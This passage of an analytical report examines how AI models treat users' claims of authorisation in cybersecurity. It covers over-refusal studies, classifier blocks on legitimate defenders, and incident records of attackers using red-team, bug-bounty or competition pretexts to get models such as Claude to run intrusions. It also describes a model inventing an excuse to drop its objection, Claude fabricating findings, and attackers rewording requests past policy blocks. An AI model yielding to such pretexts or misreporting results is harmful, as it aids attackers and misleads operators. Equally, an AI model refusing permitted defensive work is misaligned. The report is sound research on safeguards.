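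Campbell and colleagues infer that their refusal rates are upper bounds, but this doesn't follow, because the full data contain far more unflagged answers than flagged ones. If the same error rates held throughout, the search would have wrongly flagged about 102 answers and missed about 105. These errors would nearly cancel out, so the overall rate of 12.2% would be about right by coincidence.

The errors probably weren't spread evenly, though. The set phrases that the search counts as refusals include "potentially malicious" and "potentially dangerous". A helpful answer about malware might tell a student to isolate a potentially malicious file, and advice on hardening could easily mention potentially dangerous services. The search would count both as refusals, which would inflate the refusal rates for the tasks and vocabulary that the study singles out. The list of authorisation markers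 has a similar problem because it includes "defender", which is also the name of Microsoft's antivirus software.

These problems don't make an effect of authorisation unlikely, and a later experiment in a different field avoids the worst of them. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) gave four small open-weight models 1,000 benign requests that sound harmful, each with and without an opening sentence in which the user claimed a legal role. They set the models to always choose their most likely output, which largely removes chance variation.

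Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Apertus refused more often when the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or legal counsel to a supreme court, and the court claim generally had the larger effect. Refusals rose about twofold to twentyfold. Gemma and Apertus refused more often after a polite claim to work for a court than after an explicit instruction to ignore content restrictions. The fourth model, Qwen 3, refused only 21 of the 1,000 requests without a claim, and the claims made no significant difference.

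The effect also appeared on real documents for some models. Kucherenko and colleagues asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments. With the court claim, Llama's refusal rate on the English versions rose from 18.8% to 69.0%. Gemma and Qwen refused almost none of the paragraphs with or without the claim. Apertus's refusal rate rose from 1.1% to 19.3% in French but only from 0.8% to 2.5% in German.

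This is much better evidence that adding a claim can cause refusals. It doesn't establish that authority is the cause, because the experiment didn't compare the claim with an irrelevant opening sentence. The models are also far smaller than the ones most security workers use. All the requests were benign, so the experiment can't show how a lawyer's title would affect refusals of harmful requests.

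### Over-refusal in newer models

The three models in the competition study date from 2024, before OpenAI introduced safe completions. Newer models seem to refuse legitimate security requests much less often.

In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) put real questions from a public security forum to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and three versions of GPT-5.6. When asked 25 clearly benign questions with no earlier conversation, the models gave full answers in 199 of 200 cases. The researchers also asked 50 ambiguous questions, whose answers could help an attacker or whose posters had not made clear what they were allowed to do. Of these 400 cases, 301 produced full answers, 76 produced partial answers and 9 produced refusals, 8 of which came from MiniMax M2.5. In the other 14, the provider blocked the request before the model could answer.

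A low refusal rate on benign questions can mean a model is good at telling benign requests from harmful ones, or that it rarely refuses anything. Yang and colleagues found that the models fully answered 102 of 200 direct requests that security experts had classed as high-risk. Agents also seem to rarely refuse. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, only GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex refused offensive tasks to any meaningful extent.

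Developers now report both how often models help with requests they should refuse and how often they refuse requests they should help with. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a test of models working as coding agents. The test used 61 malicious requests that the models should refuse and 61 dual-use or benign ones that they should help with, and ran each request ten times.

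| Model | Malicious requests refused | Dual-use and benign requests assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |

Models failed to help 0.3% to 3.1% of the time here, compared with 12.2% in the competition. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic wrote the requests and decided which ones deserved help, while the students wrote theirs during an attack. Small differences also mean little with only 61 requests. One request refused on all ten tries would be enough to produce Mythos 5.1's failure rate of 1.6%.

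Opus 5 helped most with permitted work but also refused the fewest malicious requests, which suggests that there is still a trade-off between the two goals. Anthropic reported the same trade-off in its June system card for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 refused malicious security requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more legitimate requests.

These tests left out the additional filters that Anthropic puts around its models, and filters can also block defenders' requests. This happened to Hugging Face in July 2026, while it was investigating the intrusion later traced to OpenAI's models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its staff had to submit real attack commands and malicious code to a model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. They tried commercial models first, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.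 The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (*Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI*, 2026) that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious payloads during an incident. Hugging Face distributes open-weight models, so it has an interest in this argument, but the problem was real. Its effect on the company was limited because Hugging Face had the hardware and skill to run a large model itself. A smaller organisation might have had to work without one. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

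The harm that over-refusal does to defenders is mostly unmeasured. Campbell and colleagues list among their methods a correlation between each team's refusal rate and its competition score, but report no result. A student who rewords a question and gets an answer ten seconds later loses very little, while one who gives up on a hardening task may lose the server. Campbell and colleagues worry more about automated defenders, which may have no person to reword a refused request and whose standing instructions are likely to include a claim of authorisation.

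### Claims attached to harmful requests

Most of the evidence so far concerns people with a good reason to ask. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested four kinds of request for phishing messages aimed at older people, with ten examples of each. One kind claimed an academic research purpose. The others asked directly, left out the criminal context, or told the model that its safety features were off. They sent all 40 requests to each of six models, for a total of 240 interactions, and used another model to judge whether each answer contained phishing material.

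Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 complied least. Each of the other four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek's V3.1 chat model and Llama 4 Maverick) complied with at least 70% of the requests in at least one category. Claims of a research purpose succeeded often enough that Heiding and Lermen consider them a serious threat to existing safeguards.

The test shows that models sometimes help when a request includes an unverified claim, and that some developers had trained much firmer refusals than others. It is weaker evidence that the claim caused the models to help, because the research requests weren't copies of the direct ones with a sentence added, and differed in other ways. There were also only ten examples of each kind, and seven successes in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

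*GuardPhish* (Mishra, Varshney and Sahithi, 2026) found that models that comply with disguised phishing requests can often recognise them as phishing. The researchers ran small, mostly older open-weight models offline, where no provider's filters could intervene. When asked to classify requests as phishing or legitimate, the better models caught nearly all of the phishing. The researchers then gave eight models 800 phishing requests to carry out, divided equally between websites, emails, text messages and phone scripts.

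The share of requests that produced usable phishing material ranged from 2.5% for Llama 3.1 on websites to 98.5% for Vicuna on phone scripts. Google's Gemma 2 missed only about 1% of phishing requests when used as a classifier, but it produced usable material for 45.5% of the email requests and 75% of the phone script requests.

The two tasks were not quite equivalent. The classification instructions explained at length what counts as phishing and told the models to choose that label when in doubt, but the models got no such help when asked to write. The correct labels also came mostly from a majority vote of five models, including Gemma 2, which inflates the models' measured accuracy. For the worst models, though, the gap is too large for these differences to explain. This implies that teaching a model to spot false claims would not be enough, because it would also have to act on what it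 spotted. Mishra and colleagues included both direct requests and ones with an innocent-sounding context, but they don't report the results separately, so the study doesn't show how much the context helped.

### How a claim can raise refusals and also lower them

The competition and the phishing test examined opposite kinds of request, so their seemingly contradictory results can both be right. The models already answered almost nine in ten of the students' requests, so a claim of authorisation could lower that rate much more than it could raise it. A well-trained model refuses most openly harmful requests, so a claim has more room to turn those refusals into answers.

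A claim of authorisation could plausibly cause some refusals and prevent others in the same model, by drawing attention to the sensitivity of the subject and by supplying an excuse to help. Suppose that adding the claim turns 10% of would-be answers into refusals and 10% of would-be refusals into answers. A model that refuses 12% of honest requests and 90% of harmful ones without the claim would refuse about 20% and 82% with it. The claim would make the model less useful to defenders and more useful to attackers, even though it changes answers and refusals at the same rates for both groups.

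The percentages will depend on the model, the subject and the details of the claim. A legal title barely affected Qwen 3, for example. A passing mention of the blue team may also have a different effect from a detailed account of a research project. A claim can't increase compliance with a request that a model would grant anyway, as the three models did when Linder and colleagues gave them the cloud-storage request without a malicious preamble.

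Anthropic's September system card has some direct evidence that unverified claims of authorisation still get recent models to give harmful help. In about 4,100 simulated investigations of each model, one model tried to draw out bad behaviour and another scored the results. One score covers cases where the model accepted a claim of permission it couldn't verify, then did something it would otherwise have declined. Mythos 5.1 did this about as much as Mythos 5 and more than Opus 5, an increase Anthropic calls worrying. The scores are useful only for comparing models, since they depend heavily on which scenarios the testers chose.

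Opus 5 refused fewer malicious requests than Mythos 5.1 in the coding test, yet it was less easily persuaded by unverifiable claims. A model's general readiness to refuse is therefore a poor guide to how it handles such claims. None of these studies attaches the same claim to matched harmful and legitimate security requests and gives them all to the same models, which would be the cleanest way to measure the claim's effect.

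### How much a claim should count

How a model should treat a claim of authorisation depends on who tends to make it. Suppose that out of 10,000 users, 9,900 (99%) are legitimate and 100 are attackers. Suppose also that 5% of the legitimate users claim authorisation, since most just ask their question, while 50% of the attackers do because they expect resistance. Then 495 legitimate users and 50 attackers make the claim, so someone who makes it has about a 91% chance of being legitimate (495 ÷ 545). That is lower than the 99% for all users, even though most people who make the claim are telling the truth.

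Now suppose the developer can check a credential, such as proof of employment at a security company, that 50% of legitimate users hold but only 1% of attackers do. Then 4,950 legitimate users and one attacker hold it, so the chance that a holder is legitimate is about 99.98%.

Both results come from Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds:

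odds after the evidence = odds before × (share of legitimate users with the evidence ÷ share of attackers with it)

| What the developer knows | Calculation | Odds that the user is legitimate | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 99 ÷ 1 | 99 to 1 | 99% |
| The user claims authorisation | 99 × (5% ÷ 50%) | 9.9 to 1 | about 91% |
| The user holds a checked credential | 99 × (50% ÷ 1%) | 4,950 to 1 | about 99.98% |

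Under the rule in the previous section, the model should help only if these odds are greater than the ratio of harm to benefit. If an answer would do 50 times as much harm in an attacker's hands as good in a defender's, then on these figures the model should give it to a user it knows nothing about or one with a checked credential, but refuse a user who only claims authorisation.

So a model isn't necessarily wrong to become more suspicious when a user claims authorisation, though Campbell and colleagues tend to assume it is. Whether it is wrong depends on the two percentages, which none of these studies measured.

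Attackers can also change their behaviour. If models started to refuse everyone who claimed authorisation, they would turn away 495 honest users in this example to stop 50 attackers, who could ask again without the claim. Attackers can't adapt so easily to a credential that somebody checks, although they can steal one. Even if 10% of them got one, the odds that a holder was honest would still be 495 to 1.

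Lacking a credential is only weak evidence that a user is an attacker. In the original example, 4,950 legitimate users and 99 attackers don't have one, so a developer that refused everyone without a credential would turn away 50 legitimate users for every attacker.

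## What attackers' recorded conversations and campaigns show

Real attackers also present their requests as security training, and investigators have recovered some of their conversations with models. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, draws on prompt histories and coding sessions from about ten hacking, fraud and security-testing operations. Talos is the threat-intelligence group of Cisco, a network and security vendor.

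Coding agents leave a record of the user's prompts on the computer where they run. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, Talos found its material after hackers accidentally exposed such records online. The records came from computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Talos calls the collection significant but gives no total. The session counts it does give range from 2 to 64 per operation. For one operation that stole login details, Talos recovered the operator's instruction files, the finished tools and their output, but no conversations, so nobody can tell whether the model ever objected.

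### Claims that worked and claims that didn't

Talos found that attackers often got help simply by claiming to own the equipment they were attacking. Others said they were taking part in a capture-the-flag competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws in its systems. Talos found no elaborate tricks, and in many cases the attackers did not have to provide evidence for their claims.

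One Chinese-speaking operator repeatedly described his work as a competition, although the targets appear to have been live services, including platforms that stream surveillance cameras. Over two sessions, the agent took more than 4,200 actions and found camera recordings that the operator had no account to view, some almost a day long. A later attempt to take over a server failed.

A second operator wanted to send what looked like account notices to tens of millions of email addresses. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up with the company and that the plan was close to phishing. The operator then claimed that the addresses belonged to the company's own former users, and the model dropped its objection. It could see file names that pointed to other companies, which was evidence against the claim, but it made up an innocent explanation for them.

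The safeguards in Talos's cases seem inconsistent rather than ineffective, although Talos concludes that they accomplished little even when they engaged. One Portuguese-speaking tester's agent demanded written authorisation before attacking a live website and refused to build a fake staff form for collecting passwords. In other sessions, the same person got help with attacks by briefly claiming ownership without proof. Models also frequently asked for proof when apparent novices said they were hunting for bug bounties, though repeating the claim was sometimes enough to get help.

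Some of the claims of authorisation may also have been true. One person in the collection appears to have been a researcher working within the rules of a real bounty programme, and the model rightly helped without objection. Talos could not determine whether the Portuguese-speaking tester was working for a client. Counting every claim of authorisation that got help as a successful pretext would therefore overstate how often pretexts work.

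People who truthfully say they do legitimate security work can still commit crimes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into companies and extorted them, and also claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the victims.

### Results depended on the operator's skill

Talos found that models gave both novices and experts working tools, but that novices struggled to get much further. One person with little understanding of programming asked for a tool to flood networks with traffic, supposedly to test defences for a home network. The model built it and began to object only later, around the time that large numbers of other devices started connecting. From then on, the user, who appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, had to argue with the model to get anything fixed.

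Operators with partial skills got further. The bulk emailer understood the mail business but not software, and the model did nearly all the engineering. The system had persistent faults, many of them introduced by the model, and one large email provider eventually began limiting its messages. A French-speaking operator with moderate skills had a model turn public research on a known flaw into an automated system for stealing login details. It collected data from 54 of the 9,180 computers on its target list, or about 0.6%.

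Talos says the most skilled users built tools that surprised its analysts, including systems that kept finding previously unknown vulnerabilities. The analysts judged users' skill partly from the same records that showed their results, so the link between skill and results may be somewhat circular.

Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos told Axios that companies shouldn't trust models' guardrails and should build their own protections. Cisco sells that kind of product, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Biasini also acknowledged that the models are in a difficult position, because they have to support people who do vulnerability research and red teaming for a living.

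### Posing as a security firm

The best-known case of a training pretext is the espionage campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive testing.

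Claude then carried out much of the operation itself. It looked for weaknesses, exploited them, collected login details, moved laterally through networks and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the start of an active break-in and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic estimates from the pace and volume of requests that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. That share doesn't measure uplift, because a model can do 90% of a job that its users could have done without it.

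The group attacked roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

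Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 because of its sustained activity, so the pretext worked on the model for a while but didn't hide the pattern of use from the company. Anthropic then spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts and warning victims.

Anthropic calls the role-play the key to getting Claude's help, but the operators also gave Claude small technical tasks that each looked legitimate and hid the wider purpose. The account doesn't separate the effects of these two methods, so we can't say whether claiming a false employer would have been enough by itself.

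Anthropic's admission that attackers had deceived its model is fairly credible, because the company had little to gain from making it. But Anthropic had reasons to present Claude as capable and its investigators as effective, and it argues in the same document that Claude's abilities are crucial for defence. It published no logs, so outsiders can't check the estimate of 80 to 90%.

### A bug-bounty claim in Mexico

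In February 2026 the Israeli startup Gambit Security disclosed that someone had used Claude to break into Mexican government systems. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reported that the stolen data included tax and voter information. In a fuller report in April, Gambit said the breach affected at least nine public bodies and 195 million records (Expert Insights, *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government*, 2026). Mexico has fewer than 195 million people, so the figure can't be a simple count of residents affected.

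Expert Insights reports that a solo hacker used AI to steal Mexican government data and presented the requests as bug-bounty work. Live Science attributes the theft to a small group.

Gambit asked Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, to examine one part of the campaign, an intrusion at a water utility that serves the Monterrey area. Dragos' report, *AI in the Breach*, is based on more than 350 recovered items, mostly malicious scripts that AI wrote. Claude did most of the technical work, and OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. While exploring the utility's office network, Claude identified a server linked to the industrial systems, and its importance, without being told what it was. Attempts to log in to the server failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

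Dragos says that the techniques were well known and that AI mainly made them faster to apply. It estimates that Claude cut tool development time from days or weeks to hours, though nobody timed the same attacker doing the work without AI. Dragos sells the kind of network monitoring it recommends, so it would benefit from alarm about AI, but it still writes that current models give attackers no new capabilities specific to industrial systems.

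The operation seems to have continued after it became public. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, links it to a group of attackers who were still active in June 2026.

### An amateur with stolen agents

The most complete record comes from an attacker who left all of his files on a server he had broken into. The server's owner found the intrusion, copied the attacker's working directory and gave it to the malware researchers at OALABS. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, as well as evidence that the attacker had breached at least 14 companies. He had stolen his copy of Claude Code from a software developer.

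The attacker presented all his requests as part of an authorised red-team engagement. The logs contain only ten policy violation messages, which record that a request broke the provider's rules. Nine came from Claude Opus 4.5 and one from GPT-5.2 Codex. He got around most of them by describing the request differently.

Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that most of the ten came when the attacker asked how to make money from the stolen data. The models often flagged selling stolen data as unlikely to be part of a legitimate test. Such a request is a reasonable ground for suspicion, because honest testers act much like criminals during a break-in but very differently afterwards. But the companies had already lost their data, and the attacker eventually got a list of suggestions anyway. The logs contain no evidence that he made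 any money.

Ten violations in 1,000 sessions, or about 1%, doesn't measure how often the models refused harmful requests, because a model can decline in ordinary words without triggering a policy violation. Many sessions may also have contained nothing that a model should refuse, and the recovered files included harmless work by the developer who had owned the agent. All the attacker's sessions came from one person, who could learn which descriptions worked and reuse them, so another attacker might have had very different results.

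OALABS has a stake in how often models refuse security work. Its researchers triggered several policy violations while using Claude to build a tool for analysing the attacker's logs. In an editor's note, one of them, a professional reverse engineer (someone who takes software apart to see how it works), describes his frustration with such blocks and argues against making the models refuse more red-team work. He also points out that both models were at least a generation old. The attacker was mostly not blocked, but the contrast with the researchers is based on only one team and one criminal.

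### Refusals that leave no trace

These cases show that attackers use training pretexts and that models sometimes help them. They can't show how often pretexts work, because investigators are much more likely to find attackers who got help. An attacker who gives up after a model refuses leaves no breached company, malicious scripts or server logs to find.

Suppose that 10,000 attackers try a pretext. Investigators later find records from 1 in 20 of those who got help, but only 1 in 1,000 of those who gave up after a refusal. The table compares a case where models help 10% of the attackers with one where they help 90%. All the numbers are invented.

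| | Models help 10% | Models help 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers who get help | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Records found from them | 50 | 450 |
| Attackers who give up | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Records found from them | 9 | 1 |
| Share of found records in which the model helped | 85% | 99.8% |

Nearly all the records that investigators find show a model helping an attacker. This would be true whether refusals usually hold or usually fail, so the records don't show how often they fail. The failure rate can't be estimated from the number of known cases either. That number rises when models help more often, but also when more attackers try, and nobody knows how many try.

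The refusals that do appear in the records are also unusual, because they mostly come from people who kept going. One Spanish-speaking attacker in the Talos collection spent a long time trying to persuade a model to help find flaws in an app. When it refused, he switched to a model without such restrictions and got the help he wanted. If he had given up instead, investigators might have found no record of the refusal.

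A developer can see refused requests as well as successful ones, so it could in principle correct for much of this, but the published data are not corrected in this way. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts that had enough detail about what the users did. An attacker who left after one refusal would probably not have produced enough detail to be included.

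Their data are hard to interpret for the same reason. Only 54 of the 832 accounts, or 6.5%, used a model for lateral movement. That could mean that few attackers wanted this help, that models usually refused it, or that Anthropic banned most accounts before they got that far. The share of accounts Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

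Individual case studies are even less representative. Anthropic writes that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. GTG-1002 received the highest possible risk score and was the most dangerous attacker that Guru and colleagues had observed, so it is a poor guide to what an average fraudster gets from a chatbot.

Anthropic also says it found no malicious hacking with its more capable Fable and Mythos models in the period covered by the September report, and credits their additional safeguards. The safeguards may well be the reason, but attackers may also have had less access to those models or hidden their activity better. Finding no cases is weak evidence about refusals unless we know how many people tried to use the models for hacking.

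The records are somewhat better evidence that a false claim can cause a model to help. In the bulk-email case, the model objected, then changed its answer after the operator made a new claim about the addresses. This is stronger evidence than a conversation that opens with the pretext, where the model might have helped anyway. It is weaker than a controlled test, because the operator had been arguing with the model for some time and the claim was only the last thing he tried.

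### What the attackers could have done alone

Uplift is even harder to estimate from incident records than the failure rate, because investigators see only what attackers did with the model's help. In its September report, Anthropic judges that several of the campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. Its investigators are well placed to make that estimate, but they had no comparison group to check it against.

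Some details suggest that the attackers could have done a fair amount by themselves. Cybersecurity Dive (2026), reporting Gambit's findings, notes that the attackers hacked several of the Mexican victims manually, so the whole theft can't be attributed to the model. GTG-1002 had a state's resources and relied mostly on freely available testing tools. In the Talos collection, a Turkish-speaking criminal ran a cryptocurrency-mining operation that peaked at 582 hijacked programs mining at once. He used AI throughout his servers, but the recovered conversations don't show him using it to build or run the mining tools.

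The amateur who breached 14 companies is the strongest evidence in the other direction. He often gave only vague instructions, and the agent researched the targets, wrote the attack code and collected the data. Help Net Security quotes the researchers' view that the agent supplied much of the structure and skill he appeared to lack. His inexperience also showed when he asked Claude, in the same set of sessions, to edit a CV containing his full name. He seems very unlikely to have done as well with a search engine. But he might have breached some of the 14 with public attack code and automated scanning tools, and we can't tell from the logs how many.

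## Verified access, classifiers and account monitoring

The cover story that deceived Claude in the GTG-1002 campaign didn't hide the group's activity from Anthropic's investigators. Developers use several checks that, like that investigation, don't depend on what a user claims. They run classifiers on requests and answers, monitor accounts over time, and verify who users are before giving them a less restricted model.

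### Classifiers on requests and answers

A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that runs beside the main model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers that block the response when someone asks for a potentially harmful security task or the model produces a harmful answer. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, Van de Meer (2026) recounts how a classifier stopped Claude during his coding session. Citing Anthropic's help page, he explains that the classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files, stored memories and search results as well as the user's messages.

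A classifier has no more information about a user's authority than the model does, but it performs only one task, so a developer can make it stricter without retraining the main model. Anthropic did this for Fable 5 within three weeks of its release in June 2026. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic trained Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish four categories of security request:

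| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, phishing that delivers malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, lateral movement, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) | Block until better controls can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Often allow, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
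| Benign | Log analysis, incident response, security awareness training | Allow |

The fake payroll email is hard to place in this scheme. A trainer would call it awareness training, which is benign. If it delivers malware, it is prohibited, and if it steals passwords, it could count as credential theft, which is high-risk. Anthropic also excludes fraud and social engineering without malware "or other cyber context" from the scope of these classifiers, so other safeguards would have to handle a plain scam email.

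Anthropic sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. To illustrate the possible downside of a larger margin with invented figures, suppose users send 100,000 security requests, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| Setting | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked |
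|---|---|---|---|
| Small margin: blocks 95% of harmful requests and 5% of legitimate ones | 950 | 50 | 4,950 |
| Large margin: blocks 99% of harmful requests and 20% of legitimate ones | 990 | 10 | 19,800 |

The larger margin stops 40 more harmful requests and blocks 14,850 more legitimate ones, or about 370 for each additional harmful request stopped. That is a good trade only if a harmful answer does more than about 370 times as much damage as a wrongful block. Even with the small margin, legitimate users receive 84% of the blocks because they far outnumber malicious users.

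Some blocks look hard to justify. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes being blocked after asking Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in new configuration options for Git, a tool programmers use to track changes to code. In August, Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* that many defenders were experiencing high refusal rates across the leading models.

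According to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), when Fable 5.2 blocks a security request, Anthropic supplies a response from the older Opus 4.8 instead. This may still help defenders whom the classifier wrongly blocked, but it may also give attackers whatever uplift Opus 4.8 provides.

Anthropic's published figures for Fable mostly count how often the safeguards trigger, not how often they are wrong. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports Anthropic's statement that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggered a switch to the older model. Most people don't use Claude for security work, so the rate for those who do could be much higher. If one session in ten concerns security, a 4% overall rate could mean the safeguards interrupt 40% of security sessions.

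In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and about 60% fewer security requests. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust, but the number of blocks can't confirm this. In the large-margin example, a 60% fall would reduce blocks from 20,790 to 8,316. Those 8,316 blocks could include all 990 harmful requests or only half of them.

When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that secure critical software, it said that making cyber safeguards "both strong and precise enough" was a major challenge.

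### Monitoring accounts over time

Monitoring can use evidence from beyond a single conversation. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes a system that looks for malicious security activity across its products. When activity seems unsafe, the company may block an answer, send the request to a less capable model or consider action against the user. Automated systems and human reviewers both contribute to that decision, which considers severity and repeat behaviour.

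OpenAI also analyses use after the fact. Its *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes comparing possible misuse with outside intelligence to identify known attackers and compromised accounts. The company can then lower an account's quota, make the user log in again, or reduce or remove their access.

Weak signals become much more useful when a developer can add them up across an account's requests. Suppose a detector flags 2% of an ordinary user's requests and 20% of an attacker's. The developer can learn little from a single request, since the detector misses four out of five of the attacker's. But if each user sends 50 requests and the developer investigates every account with at least six flags, it will investigate about 95% of attackers and only about one in 2,000 ordinary users, assuming the flags are independent.

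Penetration testers ask about break-ins every working day, so the detector might flag 20% of their requests too, and the developer would then investigate 95% of the testers. A longer record helps distinguish an attacker from an accountant, but not necessarily from a tester who does the same work with permission.

Monitoring is also slower than a classifier. GTG-1002 had already broken into some of its targets when Anthropic intervened. Each developer sees only its own service, while OpenAI warns that attackers already use several models, accounts and platforms. OpenAI wants AI companies to share signs of abuse, which would give them a more complete picture but spread information about users more widely.

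The main drawback of monitoring for honest users is less privacy. Forrester reports that Anthropic made 30-day data retention mandatory for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even for businesses that might prefer to leave no record. Honest users also run some risk of losing an account because their lawful work looks suspicious.

### OpenAI's trusted access and cyber models

A developer can relax its other safeguards for people with verified credentials, because these are much stronger evidence of honesty than unverified claims.

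OpenAI started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber around the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. It had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and added classifiers to detect suspicious activity. It acknowledged that these measures could affect legitimate security workers while it adjusted them.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels the programme had by May 2026. Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Approved defenders got the same model with fewer classifier blocks on work such as malware analysis and checking whether a patch works, but OpenAI still blocked credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. A smaller group, at first defenders of critical infrastructure, could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised red teaming and penetration testing. OpenAI had trained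 that model mainly to be more permissive rather than more capable.

In August OpenAI reorganised access into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removes the system-level safeguards around general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that has further training in specialised security tasks and refuses less often. Both are open to approved individuals and organisations doing authorised work. The company checks applicants' identities, requires legal attestations, and restricts and monitors what they do.

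OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) also contains the widely noticed comparison between these models. In an internal test, the company measured how often each model responded to requests for advanced security work, such as bypassing login checks and gaining higher permissions.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
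| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

GPT-5.6-Cyber's 95% figure and its 63-fold lead over Sol measure willingness to answer, not skill. OpenAI's tests of skill gave mixed results. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into working exploits in one test, but Sol did better on a harder exploitation test under the standard step limit. Sol also did better on a test of finding and reporting flaws, partly because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter reports.

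In the first two rows, removing the outside safeguards raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point, because Sol's refusal training alone stopped almost all the answers to these requests. The test doesn't show that the classifiers are unnecessary, since they might have stopped most of the answers too if the model had been willing to give them.

The 1.5% also doesn't measure how well Sol would resist a training pretext. The example OpenAI published asks for the work outright, without any claim of authorisation. OpenAI doesn't say how many requests were in the test, so the precision of the percentages is hard to judge. The 5% that GPT-5.6-Cyber failed to complete is the closest figure here to an over-refusal rate for approved testers, provided that they should be able to make all the test requests.

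### One Anthropic model with two sets of safeguards

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos 5.2 is for approved users. Two people can therefore send the same request to essentially the same model and get different treatment because of what Anthropic knows about them.

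Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes a three-tier programme for people seeking access for security work. Every tier includes Mythos, with safeguards that vary by tier.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main work it covers | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported vulnerabilities | No default limit for organisations; one person for an individual approval |
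| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 |

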